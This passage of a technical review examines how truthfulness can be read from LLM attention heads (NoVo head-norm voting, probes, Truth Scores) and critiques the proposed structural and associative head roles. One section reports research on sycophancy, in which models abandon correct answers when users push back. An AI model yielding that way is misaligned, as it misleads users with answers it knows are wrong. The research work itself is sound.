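| 2 | Lowest | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.2 | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Highest | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | Arthritis |

The true answer wins by two votes to one. The result would be the same if voter 3 had a norm of 2.9 on arthritis, because the size of a voter's preference doesn't affect its vote. The result does depend on each voter's direction, meaning whether it picks the answer with the highest or the lowest norm. If all three voters had to pick the highest, voter 2 would vote for longer fingers and the vote would be a three-way tie. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, Ho and colleagues got 72.58% on MC1 when every head used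 its highest norm, 76.74% when every head used its lowest, and 78.09% when each head had its own direction. The model's own log-probabilities gave 53.86%.

Thirty questions is a small sample for choosing among 1,024 heads. With four options per question, a head whose answers are random has about a 5% chance of getting 12 or more right, and the method roughly doubles that chance by testing two directions per head and keeping the better one. Around 100 such heads could therefore reach 40% by luck. Scores also move in steps of 3.3 points, so many heads tie. This is probably why Mistral has 251 voters, when a strict 85th-percentile cut would leave about 154.

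The TruthfulQA result is not due to lucky selection. Ho and colleagues chose the voting heads using ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and then tested them on TruthfulQA. They repeated the procedure with 200 random draws of 30 questions, and Mistral's score stayed between 77.23% and 80.78%.

Individual heads are much less accurate than the vote. Across all 1,024 heads in Mistral, average accuracy on TruthfulQA was 37.29%, and half of the heads scored between 31.43% and 41.49%. The best head reached 69.77%, well above the accuracy obtained from the model's log-probabilities, but nobody could have identified it without the test results. The 251 heads used in the vote averaged about 41%.

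A vote among sources this weak can work because the true answer only needs more votes than any other. Suppose 41% of the sources choose the true answer and the rest split evenly among three false ones. Each false answer then gets just under 20%, and the true one wins easily. It would lose if more than 41% chose the same false answer, so the result depends on how varied the sources' errors are as well as on how accurate the sources are.

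### Removing voters from the tally

To examine this variety, Ho and colleagues added voters one at a time, from the most to the least accurate, and found that the score stopped improving after about 240. They also listed which TruthfulQA questions each voter got wrong and grouped voters with similar lists into six clusters of 16 to 79 voters. Removing voters evenly from all the clusters preserved accuracy better than emptying one cluster before starting on the next, and emptying a cluster caused a sharp drop in accuracy.

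Voters in the same cluster are therefore partly interchangeable, while voters in different clusters answer different questions correctly. The size of the drop also depends on the voting rule. Weighting the remaining voters differently might reduce it, and Ho and colleagues report a slightly better result, 79.44%, when every head votes with a weight based on its accuracy.

Removing a voter changes only the tally, after the model has finished running. Unlike in an ablation, the head still adds its output to the residual stream, so every later layer receives the same input as before and Mistral's own MC1 score doesn't change. The test therefore shows which heads the readout needs, but not whether the model needs them. In the invented example, removing voter 2 would produce a one-all tie between the true answer and arthritis, but wouldn't change the probability the model gives to either.

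### How special the selected heads are

If the voters measured truth in general, the questions used to choose them should matter little. This holds for some tests, such as ARC-Easy, where Ho and colleagues scored 84.70% with voters chosen on its own training questions and between 75.39% and 83.81% with voters from nine other sets. The choice mattered far more on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Accuracy there was 70.11% with HellaSwag's own voters, 49.64% with voters from ARC-Easy and 41.86% with voters from CommonsenseQA 2.0, a set of common-sense questions. When they chose the voters using 30 of HellaSwag's own questions, Mistral scored 63.35%, compared with 75.28% by log-probability.

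Some of what selection finds must be specific to the type of question, because voters from one set of questions do much worse than voters from another on the same test. A defender of the truth interpretation could reply that continuations of a story aren't true or false. Ho and colleagues make a similar point about PIQA, a test of physical common sense. One item about a bucket counts "can hold paint" as correct and "can hold acid" as wrong, although many buckets can hold both. Log-probability has an advantage when the right answer is merely the most typical one. But this defence doesn't explain the gap between the two sets of voters.

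More direct evidence comes from replacing selected heads with random ones. In *HalluTracer*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply a probe to the output of one head in each layer to estimate whether a statement is true, then average the results over all layers. They normally use the head with the best training score in each layer. As a control, they drew one head per layer at random, 50 times, and they also tried the worst head in each layer. The scores below are AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a random false statement as more likely to be false than a random true one. Guessing gives 50%.

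| Llama-2-7B, AUROC (%) | Best heads | Random heads | Worst heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval2 | 80.8 | 80.4 | 78.7 |
| TrueFalse | 95.4 | 94.7 | 91.7 |
| HELM | 88.3 | 88.0 | 87.0 |

Across three models and three sets of statements, random heads scored at most 0.7 points below the best ones. Each score averages over every layer, so this doesn't show that a single random head would do nearly as well. Guo and colleagues also compared heads within a layer and found that the heads' probes largely agreed, with average correlations of 0.65 to 0.75. By their measure, the 32 heads in a Llama-2-7B layer are equivalent to fewer than six independent heads. In 2023, Li and colleagues similarly found that a probe on all of LLaMA's heads together reached only 84.4%, barely more than the best head alone.

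The shared residual stream may explain why truth can be read from a head. If earlier layers have written a truth signal at some position, any later head that attends to that position will probably carry some of it, whatever else the head does. Guo and colleagues read truth directly from the residual stream about as well as from the selected heads, and 1.8 to 2.3 points better on HELM. High probe accuracy on a head is therefore poor evidence that the head produced the signal.

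Differences between the tests may explain why this seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' experiment, in which many heads scored near chance. Li and colleagues scored each head separately, and TruthfulQA's misconceptions are probably harder to detect than the plain false statements in a set like TrueFalse. In Guo and colleagues' tests, a detector that used only the length of the statement scored at most 55.5%, so length alone doesn't explain their results, but subtler differences in wording might.

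Guo and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, but to predict whether the model's own answer would contain an error. They read activations at the last token of the prompt, before the answer began, and reached 71% to 81%. Those activations can't depend on the answer, but they determine it when the model always chooses its most probable token, so they can show that an error is likely. Part of the signal may just be that some kinds of question are harder than others.

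*Truth scores within model families.* Another test of whether a set of heads is special is whether the same heads stand out in related models. In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave models a passage or image as context, a question about it, and an answer that was either faithful to the context or invented. They trained a probe on each head at the answer's last token and called the probe's validation accuracy the head's Truth Score. The score measures agreement with the context, so a head could score well on facts that the model's weights don't contain, such as the capital of an imaginary country.

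Choi and colleagues compared the language models Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5 with versions that other developers had adapted to handle images. Within each family, the Truth Scores of corresponding heads had correlations of 0.77 to 0.98. The correlations fell to between 0.51 and 0.64 when the researchers measured Vicuna and its adapted versions on different datasets. Between Vicuna and Mistral-7B, which share no training, the correlations were only 0.04 to 0.08.

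The similarity between Vicuna and the models adapted from it is expected, because adaptation changed Vicuna's attention weights by an average of only about 0.03 on the scale Choi and colleagues used, while Vicuna and Mistral differed by about 1.01. Mistral may still have such heads despite the low correlation, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Nothing in training would make the fifth head of a Mistral layer do the same job as the fifth head in Vicuna. Choi and colleagues also report that 16 of the 20 highest-scoring heads in LLaVA-1.5, one of Vicuna's descendants, are in layers 10 to 31. This is a weak concentration, since those layers contain 69% of all the model's heads.

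They then used the scores to change the models. Their method, TruthProbe, multiplies each head's output by

g = 1 + λS

where S is the head's normalized Truth Score and λ sets the strength. Heads with high scores have more influence and none is switched off. Results were mixed. In image descriptions by LLaVA-1.5, the share of mentioned objects that weren't in the picture fell from 6.99% to 5.36%, but in those by Qwen2.5-VL-Omni it rose from 5.26% to 5.94% with scores taken from the base model. On HaluEval, where the model judges whether a given answer is factual or invented, scores from Llama 2 raised Vicuna's accuracy from 38.89% to 48.47%. A coin toss would get about 50%. Vicuna's recall, the share of positive cases it identified, jumped from 9.44% to 68.82%, so much of the gain may come from giving the positive verdict more often rather than from telling the two kinds of answer apart.

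A head that separates true from false answers might also track something related, such as whether the model is about to give in to the user. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which a model answers correctly, the user replies "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model switches to a wrong answer. They trained probes for this behaviour on every head and compared the probes' directions with truthful directions found by Li and colleagues' method.

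About a third of the top 32 heads were the same for both. This overlap is limited but larger than expected by chance. Gemma-3-4B, one of the two models, has 272 heads, so two random sets of 32 would share only about four. Within individual heads, the two directions were slightly opposed, with an average cosine of −0.22. This makes sense because a model that gives in ends up with a false answer.

Steering separated the truthful and sycophancy directions more clearly. Steering Gemma along the truthful direction improved its answers both before and after the challenge, but barely changed how often it abandoned a correct answer. Steering it against the sycophancy direction reduced that rate from 40.7% to 34.4% and left accuracy largely intact. In Llama-3.2-3B, the rate fell from 51.7% to 25.0%, although steering along random directions in the heads also lowered it, to 42.7%.

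Genadi and colleagues found an especially large gap outside the attention heads between how accurately probes detected sycophancy and how much steering along the probes' directions changed it. A probe on Gemma's residual stream was 99.6% accurate, but steering there left the sycophancy rate at 41.2%. Probes on the MLP layers were similarly accurate, but steering there raised the rate to 43.9%. Wording may account for some of the near-perfect accuracy, since sycophantic replies in the study's examples open with phrases like "You are absolutely correct to question me!"

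### How a truth signal could arise in training

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that a network trained to predict text separates true from false because false statements tend to occur together, which makes the distinction useful for prediction. If a page claims that the moon landing was a hoax, its next claim is more likely to be false too. In a collection of annotated news articles, they found that 2.09% of the events that the annotators had classified with certainty had not happened. Two events from the same article were both of this kind about twice as often as chance would predict.

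They built a toy version of this situation. Each training example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that works out from the first pair which kind of example it is reading can predict the last token better. If there are many possible attributes, the gain approaches

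H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

which is one bit when ρ is 0.5 and about 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99.

In their simplest model, with one layer and one head, the signal comes from comparing what the model has memorized with what it reads. Take the pair "South Carolina, Charleston". Charleston is the capital of West Virginia, and the head adds roughly this to the residual stream:

− South Carolina + West Virginia + Columbia − Charleston

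Each name stands for a vector at right angles to the others. If all four have length 1, their sum has length √4 = 2. For the correct pair, "South Carolina, Columbia", the terms cancel and the length is zero. The trained model's coefficients aren't all equal, so the terms cancel only partially, but the true pair still gives the shorter vector. A normalization step then divides the stream by its length, which amplifies the model's prediction after a true pair and flattens it after a false one. It also makes the two cases linearly separable, which they were not before.

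This is one reason why vector length, which NoVo uses, might carry information about truth. It can explain only part of NoVo's success, because it predicts that true statements have lower norms, but voting by highest norm alone also worked well on Mistral. In addition, Ho and colleagues measure the head's output before W_O is applied.

When Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small transformer on such examples with ρ at 0.99, it memorized the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches. A linear truth signal appeared after about 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, the model became less confident in the memorized attribute after a false pair. The signal appeared later when false examples were rarer, and did not appear when there were none. Small transformers trained on natural-language facts went through the same two phases.

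Evidence from large models supports the hypothesis better than it supports the mechanism. When two false sentences preceded a factual statement, Llama-3-8B gave the correct final word about 4.6 times less probability than when two true ones did. Adding a vector that pointed from false towards true at layer 11 tended to raise that probability again. In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training, both memorization and the truth signal grew gradually:

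| Training step | Facts completed correctly (%) | Probe AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 46.7 |
| 3,000 | 24.2 | 58.7 |
| 20,000 | 65.5 | 75.4 |
| 80,000 | 82.2 | 79.9 |
| 143,000 | 87.5 | 83.1 |

The probe improved well before memorization levelled off, so the phases overlap. This may be because training kept introducing new facts. Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalization creates the signal in Pythia, and they present their mechanism as one of several possibilities.

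Their account also treats the true attribute as the one that most often accompanies a subject in the training text. A signal learned this way could mark a popular misconception as true, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Yet voting heads chosen using school science questions correctly answer 78% of TruthfulQA, which tests for such misconceptions. Either some heads carry a signal that reflects more than frequency, or part of this accuracy comes from clues in the wording of TruthfulQA's answers.

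## Structural and associative heads: the evidence for two roles

A vote among 251 of Mistral-7B-Instruct's heads gets 78% of TruthfulQA right, but that score doesn't explain why a head's norm would differ between a true answer and a false one. Ho and colleagues propose that these heads fall into two groups, one that responds to the structure of the whole statement and one that responds to links between particular words. If they are right, information about truth reaches the end of a sentence by two routes, and removing one group of heads should cause different errors from removing the other.

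### How the voters got their labels

A head's output at the last position is the sum, over all tokens, of each token's attention weight times its value vector. Ho and colleagues plotted the terms of this sum as heat maps, and did the same for earlier positions. Over each map they drew a line showing how much larger the voter's norm was on the correct answer than on a wrong one.

The paper presents three voters as typical. In voter 527, most tokens near the end attend strongly to themselves. Its advantage on the correct answer is largest at the last three positions. Moving back from there, it drops sharply in the middle of the sequence and slowly recovers at the first two tokens. Voters 509 and 665 put more weight on other tokens, for example on the link between "can" and "fly", and their advantage is far larger where such words occur than at the end. Heads are numbered from zero, with 32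 per layer, so these three are in the 17th, 16th and 21st layers.

Ho and colleagues call a voter Type-1, or structural, if it attends mainly to periods and final tokens, and Type-2, or associative, if it attends mainly to links between individual tokens. In their examples, some structural voters also focus on conjunctions. Some associative voters focus on qualifiers and superlatives, but others are "seemingly random", so Type-2 is partly a catch-all. Every voter gets one of the two labels, but the paper gives no numerical rule for assigning them.

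| Mistral-7B-Instruct on TruthfulQA | Voters | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Best voter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural (Type-1) | 165 | 42.17 | 9.46 | 69.77 |
| Associative (Type-2) | 86 | 39.49 | 9.59 | 63.89 |

The two groups' accuracies overlap almost completely. If accuracies are roughly normally distributed, a random structural voter is more accurate than a random associative one about 58% of the time. Ho and colleagues also find neither type clearly better. In Llama 2, where they plotted the voters' locations, both types are evenly spread from about the ninth layer upwards. Since neither accuracy nor depth tells the types apart, the distinction depends on the heat maps.

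Those maps can hide a large term in the sum, because each term is a vector and each cell shows only the average of its components. The vector (3, −3) has an average of zero and a length of 4.24, while (0.5, 0.5) has an average of 0.5 and a length of 0.71. The first would appear blank on the map and the second coloured, although the first can matter far more to the norm. Each head in Mistral has 128 components, so many positive and negative values could cancel.

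The 251 voters probably include many heads that tied at the selection threshold, since a strict cut would leave about 154. Ho and colleagues report the mix of types for eight datasets, and the totals range from 183 to 261. All are above 154, as expected if the rule keeps every head tied at the threshold. This matters for the two roles because a low threshold lets in heads that did well on the 30 questions by luck. The weakest voters score about 26% on TruthfulQA, close to guessing, so they may have no role in tracking truth even though they still get a label.

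A more serious gap is that Ho and colleagues report the mix of head types only for voters, which leaves no base rate for comparison. About 66% of the TruthfulQA voters are structural, but if 66% of all heads in the upper layers attend mainly to periods and final tokens, that figure is not evidence about truth. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of how Mistral-7B represents people's demographic identity, shows why the base rate matters. It scored all 1,024 heads on how well their readout matched survey data. For the two kinds of attribute with the strongest signal, 84% to 92% of heads passed a correlation of 0.3, compared with 5% for combinations of race and religion, so passing is unusual only for those combinations.

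### Three tests

Ho and colleagues tested their interpretation in three ways on Mistral and TruthfulQA, and extended the last test to seven other datasets. In each test they changed either the text or where they read the norms, but did not remove any heads from the model.

| Test | What two roles would predict | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Read the norms further from the end of the sequence | Structural voters lose accuracy first | They did, but further back they did better than associative voters |
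| Insert random characters and punctuation | Structural voters suffer more, because any insertion disturbs the overall structure | They did, and both types approached guessing at extreme levels |
| Remove the final period | Datasets with more structural voters lose more accuracy | Four datasets lost 16 to 35 points and four lost practically nothing |

The position test is partly circular. Ho and colleagues describe voter 527 as structural partly because its advantage is largest at the last three positions. If voters' advantages at different positions influenced the labels, structural voters had to lose accuracy when read at earlier positions.

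The later part of the curve is harder to interpret than it looks. Suppose the question is "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" and each word and punctuation mark counts as one token. Thirteen tokens from the end, the reading for the answer "Nothing in particular happens if you crack your knuckles a lot." falls on the question mark, while the reading for "Your fingers will slowly grow longer." falls on "crack". Because of the causal mask, the answer cannot affect the norm at either position. The two norms differ because they belong to different tokens, and which tokens they are depends only on the length of each answer. Any accuracy above guessing at this distance therefore comes from the lengths of the answers or from how the researchers handled them, which was to exclude sequences of extreme length and pad the rest with earlier norms.

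Ho and colleagues explain the late advantage of structural voters differently. They suggest that near the start of a sequence, these voters can still classify very short assertions, such as "no", while associative voters have no associations left to use. But even a short answer comes after the question, so a reading near the start of the sequence can't include it.

The insertion test mixes two disturbances that should have different effects. A stray letter inside "knuckles" breaks up the word, which should hurt associative voters, while a stray comma leaves the words intact but adds a false boundary, which should hurt structural voters. Separate tests could have checked whether each type is more sensitive to the disturbance expected to hurt it. The combined test shows only that one group is more fragile than the other, which could have many causes. For instance, a head that draws on the last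 few tokens could lose most of its signal to one badly placed insertion.

Changing only the punctuation still affects more than the structural heads. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct look up an entry in a list of examples. Separating the examples with a line break instead of a space raised attention to the correct entry by 25%. *LayerCake* (2025) deliberately uses the effect of punctuation on attention by blocking excessive attention to punctuation in a model's early layers, so that more goes to other tokens. An inserted comma could therefore do its damage by changing how heads link content words, which is supposed to be the associative role.

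### The missing period

Removing the final period produced the largest effects. The results cover eight datasets which, besides those already described, include QASC (science questions with eight options), CosmosQA (questions about short everyday narratives), CICERO v2 (questions about dialogues) and Social IQA (questions about social situations). The changes below are in percentage points of voting accuracy.

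| Dataset | Structural / associative voters | Structural share | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| QASC | 209 / 51 | 80% | −34.87 |
| HellaSwag | 147 / 51 | 74% | −16.21 |
| TruthfulQA | 165 / 86 | 66% | −25.34 |
| CosmosQA | 131 / 96 | 58% | −17.05 |
| CICERO v2 | 140 / 121 | 54% | 0 |
| PIQA | 64 / 119 | 35% | 0 |
| Social IQA | 75 / 147 | 34% | 0 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 60 / 178 | 25% | −0.04 |

Ho and colleagues conclude that the period is an important source of structural information, because removing it generally affects datasets with more structural voters. The table supports a pattern like this, since the four datasets that lost accuracy are the four with the highest structural share. The probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 70.

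CICERO v2 doesn't fit this explanation. It has 140 structural voters, more than CosmosQA, and they are still the majority. If structural voters depend on the period, CICERO v2 should have lost at least several points. But the loss drops from 17 points to nothing as the structural share falls from 58% to 54%. Such an abrupt change suggests that some condition was present in four datasets and absent in the others.

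The zeros are also unlikely to come from gains and losses cancelling out. Suppose that removing the period changed whether the vote was right on 100 questions in each dataset, with gains and losses equally likely. They would cancel exactly about 8% of the time in one dataset, and about 1 time in 2,000 in all three datasets with a zero. The change of −0.04 points on CommonsenseQA 2.0 is a single question out of 2,541 in the validation set. It is much more likely that the removal left nearly all the inputs in these four datasets unchanged, as it would if their answers had no final period.

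That explanation can't be complete for PIQA. Ho and colleagues print example PIQA answers both with a final period ("can hold paint.") and without one ("tap bottom and twist"). If these examples match the model's input, many inputs did have a period. The code may have stripped final punctuation from this dataset before both measurements, or the test may have removed only periods that the prompt template added. Each dataset has its own instructions, so the templates may differ. To find out, someone would need to run the published code and print the last few tokens of every input with and without the removal. Until then, the four near-zero results are not good evidence that associative voters can work without structure.

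The answer format alone could also have produced the whole pattern. In datasets where answers end in a period, heads can attend to that period, so more voters may look structural. Removing the period can also have an effect only in those datasets. The number of structural voters and the size of the loss would then rise together even if the two roles didn't exist.

The four datasets that did lose accuracy may have done so because NoVo reads each norm at the last token, which is a simpler explanation than a loss of structure. All three answers to the knuckles question end in the same token when the period is present, but in "lot", "arthritis" and "longer" when it is removed. A head's norm depends on the token at which it is read as well as on the sentence before it, so the vote now compares norms read at three different words. NoVo also selected the voting heads and their directions using sentences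 that ended in a period. A head whose norm is highest for true answers at a period may have its lowest norm for true answers at a noun.

Choosing new voters on 30 questions without periods would separate these explanations, and Ho and colleagues estimate that selection takes under ten seconds on one processor. If accuracy on TruthfulQA recovered, the period would have mattered only as a common place to read from. If accuracy stayed low, the period itself would probably contribute something. Researchers could also end every answer with the same neutral token, so that the readings again fall on one token but not on a period.

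Much of the signal evidently survives even without reselection. Subtracting the losses from the scores in the main experiment leaves about 53% on TruthfulQA, roughly what Mistral gets from its own log-probabilities, and about 31% on QASC, where guessing would give 12.5%. Ho and colleagues report only the combined vote for this test, so we don't know whether the structural voters lost more accuracy than the associative ones. Counting the two groups' votes separately on TruthfulQA would show this.

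### Resting, reading structure or reading content

Calling a head "structural" because it attends to periods assumes that it gets information about sentence structure from them. It could attend to periods for at least two other reasons.

One is that no token is relevant to the head. Softmax forces a head's attention weights to add up to one, so the attention still has to go somewhere. Researchers call a token that collects this surplus an attention sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines a sink as a token that receives a lot of attention but contributes little information. It lists initial tokens, strong delimiters and tokens with weak meaning as typical sinks in causal language models. Punctuation acts as a sink in other architectures too. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) found that punctuation marks in the translation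 model NLLB-200 received attention in proportion to how often they occurred in the training text. It recommends filtering such tokens out before drawing conclusions from attention weights.

Ho and colleagues can partly answer this objection because their heat maps show attention multiplied by value vectors. A typical attention sink has a small value vector, so it should look faint on the map even when it gets a lot of attention.

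A sink could still explain why norms vary with truth. Suppose a head's value vector has length 0.2 at the period and length 3 at some relevant word, and the two vectors are at right angles. When the head finds no match, it puts 90% of its attention on the period and 10% on the word, and its norm is about 0.35. When it finds a match, the split changes to 40% and 60%, and the norm rises to about 1.80. The norm then measures how far attention has shifted from the period to the word. A voter that picks the lowest norm would be a head that finds a match more often in false answers.

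On this account, the same head would look structural on a sentence where it finds no match and associative on one where it does. The two types would be two states of a head, and the proportion of each would change with the dataset, as it does in the table. The proportions could also change because each dataset selects different heads. If labels are fixed, Mistral must have at least 209 structural heads (from QASC) and at least 178 associative ones (from CommonsenseQA 2.0). A list of each head's label on every dataset would show whether any heads switch.

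The period may instead hold information about content. Earlier layers can write a summary of a sentence into the stream at its end, and a head that attends there may be reading that summary. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026), which examines how multiple-choice answers form inside models, describes "content gatherer" heads that attend from the final token to positions near the end of the correct answer and bring its content forward. Such a head would fit the description of a structural voter but would be moving the content of the answer. The paper also notes that heads that look alike because they attend from the final token can perform different operations. Some copy the letter of an option, while others identify the option from its text.

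In other settings too, where a head attends is weak evidence of what it does. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), which studied 17 models on abstract sequences of symbols, idle heads and working heads attended to the same symbol on five of eight patterns. A similar ambiguity appears in *What Layers When* (2025), which trained gates to determine how much of each layer's output a token needs. The gates gave exceptionally high values to punctuation and the beginning-of-text token in all layers. The paper suggests that the model may use these tokens either to dilute attention or as reference points that mark the boundaries of a context. The second explanation is close to what a structural role would require.

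In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) replaced the punctuation marks in a stretch of text with line breaks and measured how far the probability of a later word fell. As a control, they replaced the same number of content words. They tested three small models, GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B and OPT-1.3B, at 20 or 21 distances each. Replacing punctuation lowered the probability more than replacing content words in only one of the 62 comparisons. A line break can itself mark a boundary, so this test may underestimate the importance of punctuation.

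Dangal and Shakya then added a constant to the attention scores of punctuation, articles and prepositions before the softmax. Attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24% at short range, but predictions in GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B didn't improve. The effect on OPT-1.3B averaged out to about zero, and preliminary results for Llama-3.2-3B pointed to some harm. Inserting commas at clause boundaries, however, helped the models predict words 40 to 80 tokens away. They conclude that such tokens contribute through what the model computes at their positions, not through how much attention they receive.

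None of these experiments measured truthfulness, and the models were smaller than Mistral. But if models can usually predict text about as well without a few punctuation marks, removing one period is less likely to have disrupted Mistral's processing of a TruthfulQA answer. The change in reading position more likely explains most of the 25-point drop.

### What others have reproduced

The vote's accuracy has held up. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reran NoVo on Llama-2-7B-Chat and got 70.01% on TruthfulQA, against the original 70.13%. Scores on the nine other datasets were within a point of the original ones, except on PIQA, where NoVo got 69.75% instead of 72.96%. It also got 68.67% with Qwen3-4B and 58.63% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the method works on newer models, though not equally well.

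Liu and colleagues didn't sort the voters into types, and there appears to be no independent test of the two roles. Their own method, which has the same design as NoVo but uses individual MLP units as voters, raises a doubt about whether the roles are needed to explain the vote. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it averaged 65.98% over ten datasets, compared with 57.82% for head norms. An MLP unit works at a single position, so it can't look at periods or link "can" to "fly". The residual stream at the last token must therefore already contain enough information for the vote to succeed. Attention heads may still bring that information to the last token, but a component can vote well without having produced the signal it carries.

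### An experiment that could separate the roles

To show that the roles are real, researchers would need to label heads without knowing how they perform and then remove each group from the model itself.

The labels should come from a formula. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) measured the length of what each head moved from one chosen token to later ones, and found that only three heads in the layer it examined moved a noticeable amount. Using lengths avoids the cancellation problem in the heat maps. For NoVo there is an even closer fit, because a head's norm splits exactly into one share per token:

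‖c‖ = Σ_j A_nj (v_j · c) / ‖c‖

Here c is the head's output at the last position n, and each term is the part of token j's contribution that points in the direction of c. In the earlier example of a head with output (1.2, 0.6), "Carolina" supplies 1.07 of the norm of 1.34 and "capital" supplies 0.27. A researcher could call a head structural if at least 70% of its norm comes from punctuation and the final token, associative if at most 30% does, and leave the rest unlabelled. The sentences used for labelling should be unrelated to the test questions, and all 1,024 heads should get a score, which would also supply the missing base rate. Splitting the set of sentences in two and scoring the heads on each half would show whether the types are stable or change with the input.

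Researchers still couldn't use this formula to distinguish a head that responds to structure from one that responds to a summary of the content. They could test for the difference by changing a sentence's words while keeping its structure fixed. The period's contribution should stay about the same in a head that tracks structure, and change in a head that uses the content summary.

The removal should aim for a double dissociation, a design from neuropsychology. If patients with damage to region A fail task 1 but not task 2, task 1 may simply be harder. If patients with damage to region B show the reverse, difficulty can't explain both results. The two tasks here would need true and false statements that differ either in structure or in association:

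| Task | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. | South Carolina is the capital of Columbia. |
| Substitution | Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. | Charleston is the capital of South Carolina. |

In the order task, both sentences contain the same words, so a head that detects only whether "Columbia" and "South Carolina" belong together can't distinguish them. In the substitution task, the sentences have the same structure and differ only in association. Ho and colleagues use "structure" loosely for the coherence of a whole sequence. The order task tests one possible meaning of the word, so the experiment would need to test several others.

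The researcher would then ask the model whether each statement is true and record the margin between the log-probabilities of the right and wrong verdicts. Next comes the removal of equal numbers of structural and associative heads, matched by layer, using mean ablation before the output projection. Equal numbers matter because removing 165 heads would probably do more damage than removing 86, whatever their roles. These are invented drops in the margin, in nats:

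| Heads removed | Order | Substitution |
|---|---|---|
| 80 structural | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 80 associative | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 80 random, from the same layers | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The interaction to test is (0.60 − 0.10) − (0.15 − 0.55) = 0.90. Repeatedly shuffling the labels among the 160 heads and rerunning the ablations after each shuffle would show how often an interaction this large arises by chance. Testing heads individually would work poorly, because other heads may compensate for the loss of one.

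Ho and colleagues could run an easier check with data they already have. They grouped voters into six clusters by which questions they got wrong, but don't report how many voters of each type are in each cluster. Voters with different roles should make different mistakes. If each cluster contains structural and associative voters in about the same proportion as the whole set, the labels probably describe where heads attend but not much about how they evaluate an answer.

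## Effects of wording, spelling and punctuation on the measured signal

Researchers can also leave the model intact and reword a statement, misspell it or change its punctuation. This is easier than ablation, but a single edit can change several things at once. Suppose someone mistypes one letter of "Columbia is the capital of South Carolina". If "Columbia" becomes "Colombia", the sentence is about a country and is false. "Colunbia" has no other meaning, but the model may split it into more tokens, which moves every later word to a new position. Sentences like either version are also rare in the training text. Any of these changes could explain a drop in accuracy, including in the tests where Ho and colleagues inserted random characters or removed the final period.

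Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, separated the effects of misspelling from those of tokenization. They gave models a definition, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word. The misspelling "youneg" splits into two tokens, "you" and "neg", so they compared it with the correct spelling, also split in two, as "y" and "oung". They then zeroed the 0.5% of MLP neurons that responded most specifically to typos. In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy fell from 86% to 73% on misspelled definitions and from 100% to 84% on clean ones. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Components that respond to altered text can therefore matter for ordinary text too.

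### Cues in TruthfulQA's answers

The decision tree that TurnTrout described could do well on TruthfulQA without the questions because comparing the answers can show which one is correct. Suppose three answers say in different words that you will get arthritis, and the fourth says that nothing happens. Only one answer can be correct, so the three paraphrases rule each other out and the fourth must be correct.

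A model can use this shortcut only if it sees all the answers together, which it doesn't under MC1's original scoring. The binary version by Evans and colleagues pairs the true answer with one false answer, similar in format and length where possible. They doubt that models used the shortcut, because nearly all models score better with two options than with the full list. But guessing is right 50% of the time with two options and about 20% with five, so a model could use the shortcut and still score better on the binary version.

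NoVo feeds in each answer separately but then compares them, so wording can still affect its choice. A head might produce norms of 1.2, 1.3 and 1.2 for three false answers that paraphrase one another, and 1.7 or 0.8 for a true answer with different wording. If the true answer is equally likely to have the highest or the lowest norm, a head that always picks the highest will be right half the time instead of a quarter, without any information about truth. A vote among many such heads could do much better. This effect may account for part of NoVo's 78% on TruthfulQA, and for the success there of voters chosen on science questions. It is less likely to explain NoVo's results on the science questions themselves, where paraphrased options are presumably rare. Running NoVo on the binary version of TruthfulQA would test this, because neither of two answers can be the odd one out.

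Single answers in the binary version still contain cues to whether they are true. Namjoo and colleagues found that 25% of its true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of its false ones. They built a simple classifier that uses only six features of an answer's style, including its length and how many negations and hedges it contains. It labels 68.9% of answers correctly, or 62.5% without the negation count.

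Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned a small language model to choose between the two answers without seeing the question. It chose correctly on 83% of pairs it had not trained on. Some of that accuracy may come from knowledge, because a model can judge a complete claim such as "Nothing in particular happens if you crack your knuckles a lot" without the question. Chandak and colleagues also note that models don't necessarily use such shortcuts when they can see the question.

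If a model uses a wording cue such as an opening negation, an ablation can wrongly suggest that the removed part carried factual signal. Imagine a model that knows nothing about the topics. When only one of the two answers opens with a negation, it picks that answer, and otherwise it guesses. If negations occur independently in the two answers, only the true answer opens with one in 23.5% of pairs, and only the false answer does in 4.5%. The model gets the 23.5% right, the 4.5% wrong and half of the remaining 72% right, for a score of 59.5%. Ablating the head that detects opening negations lowers the score to 50%, which is about 75 fewer correct answers on the 790 pairs.

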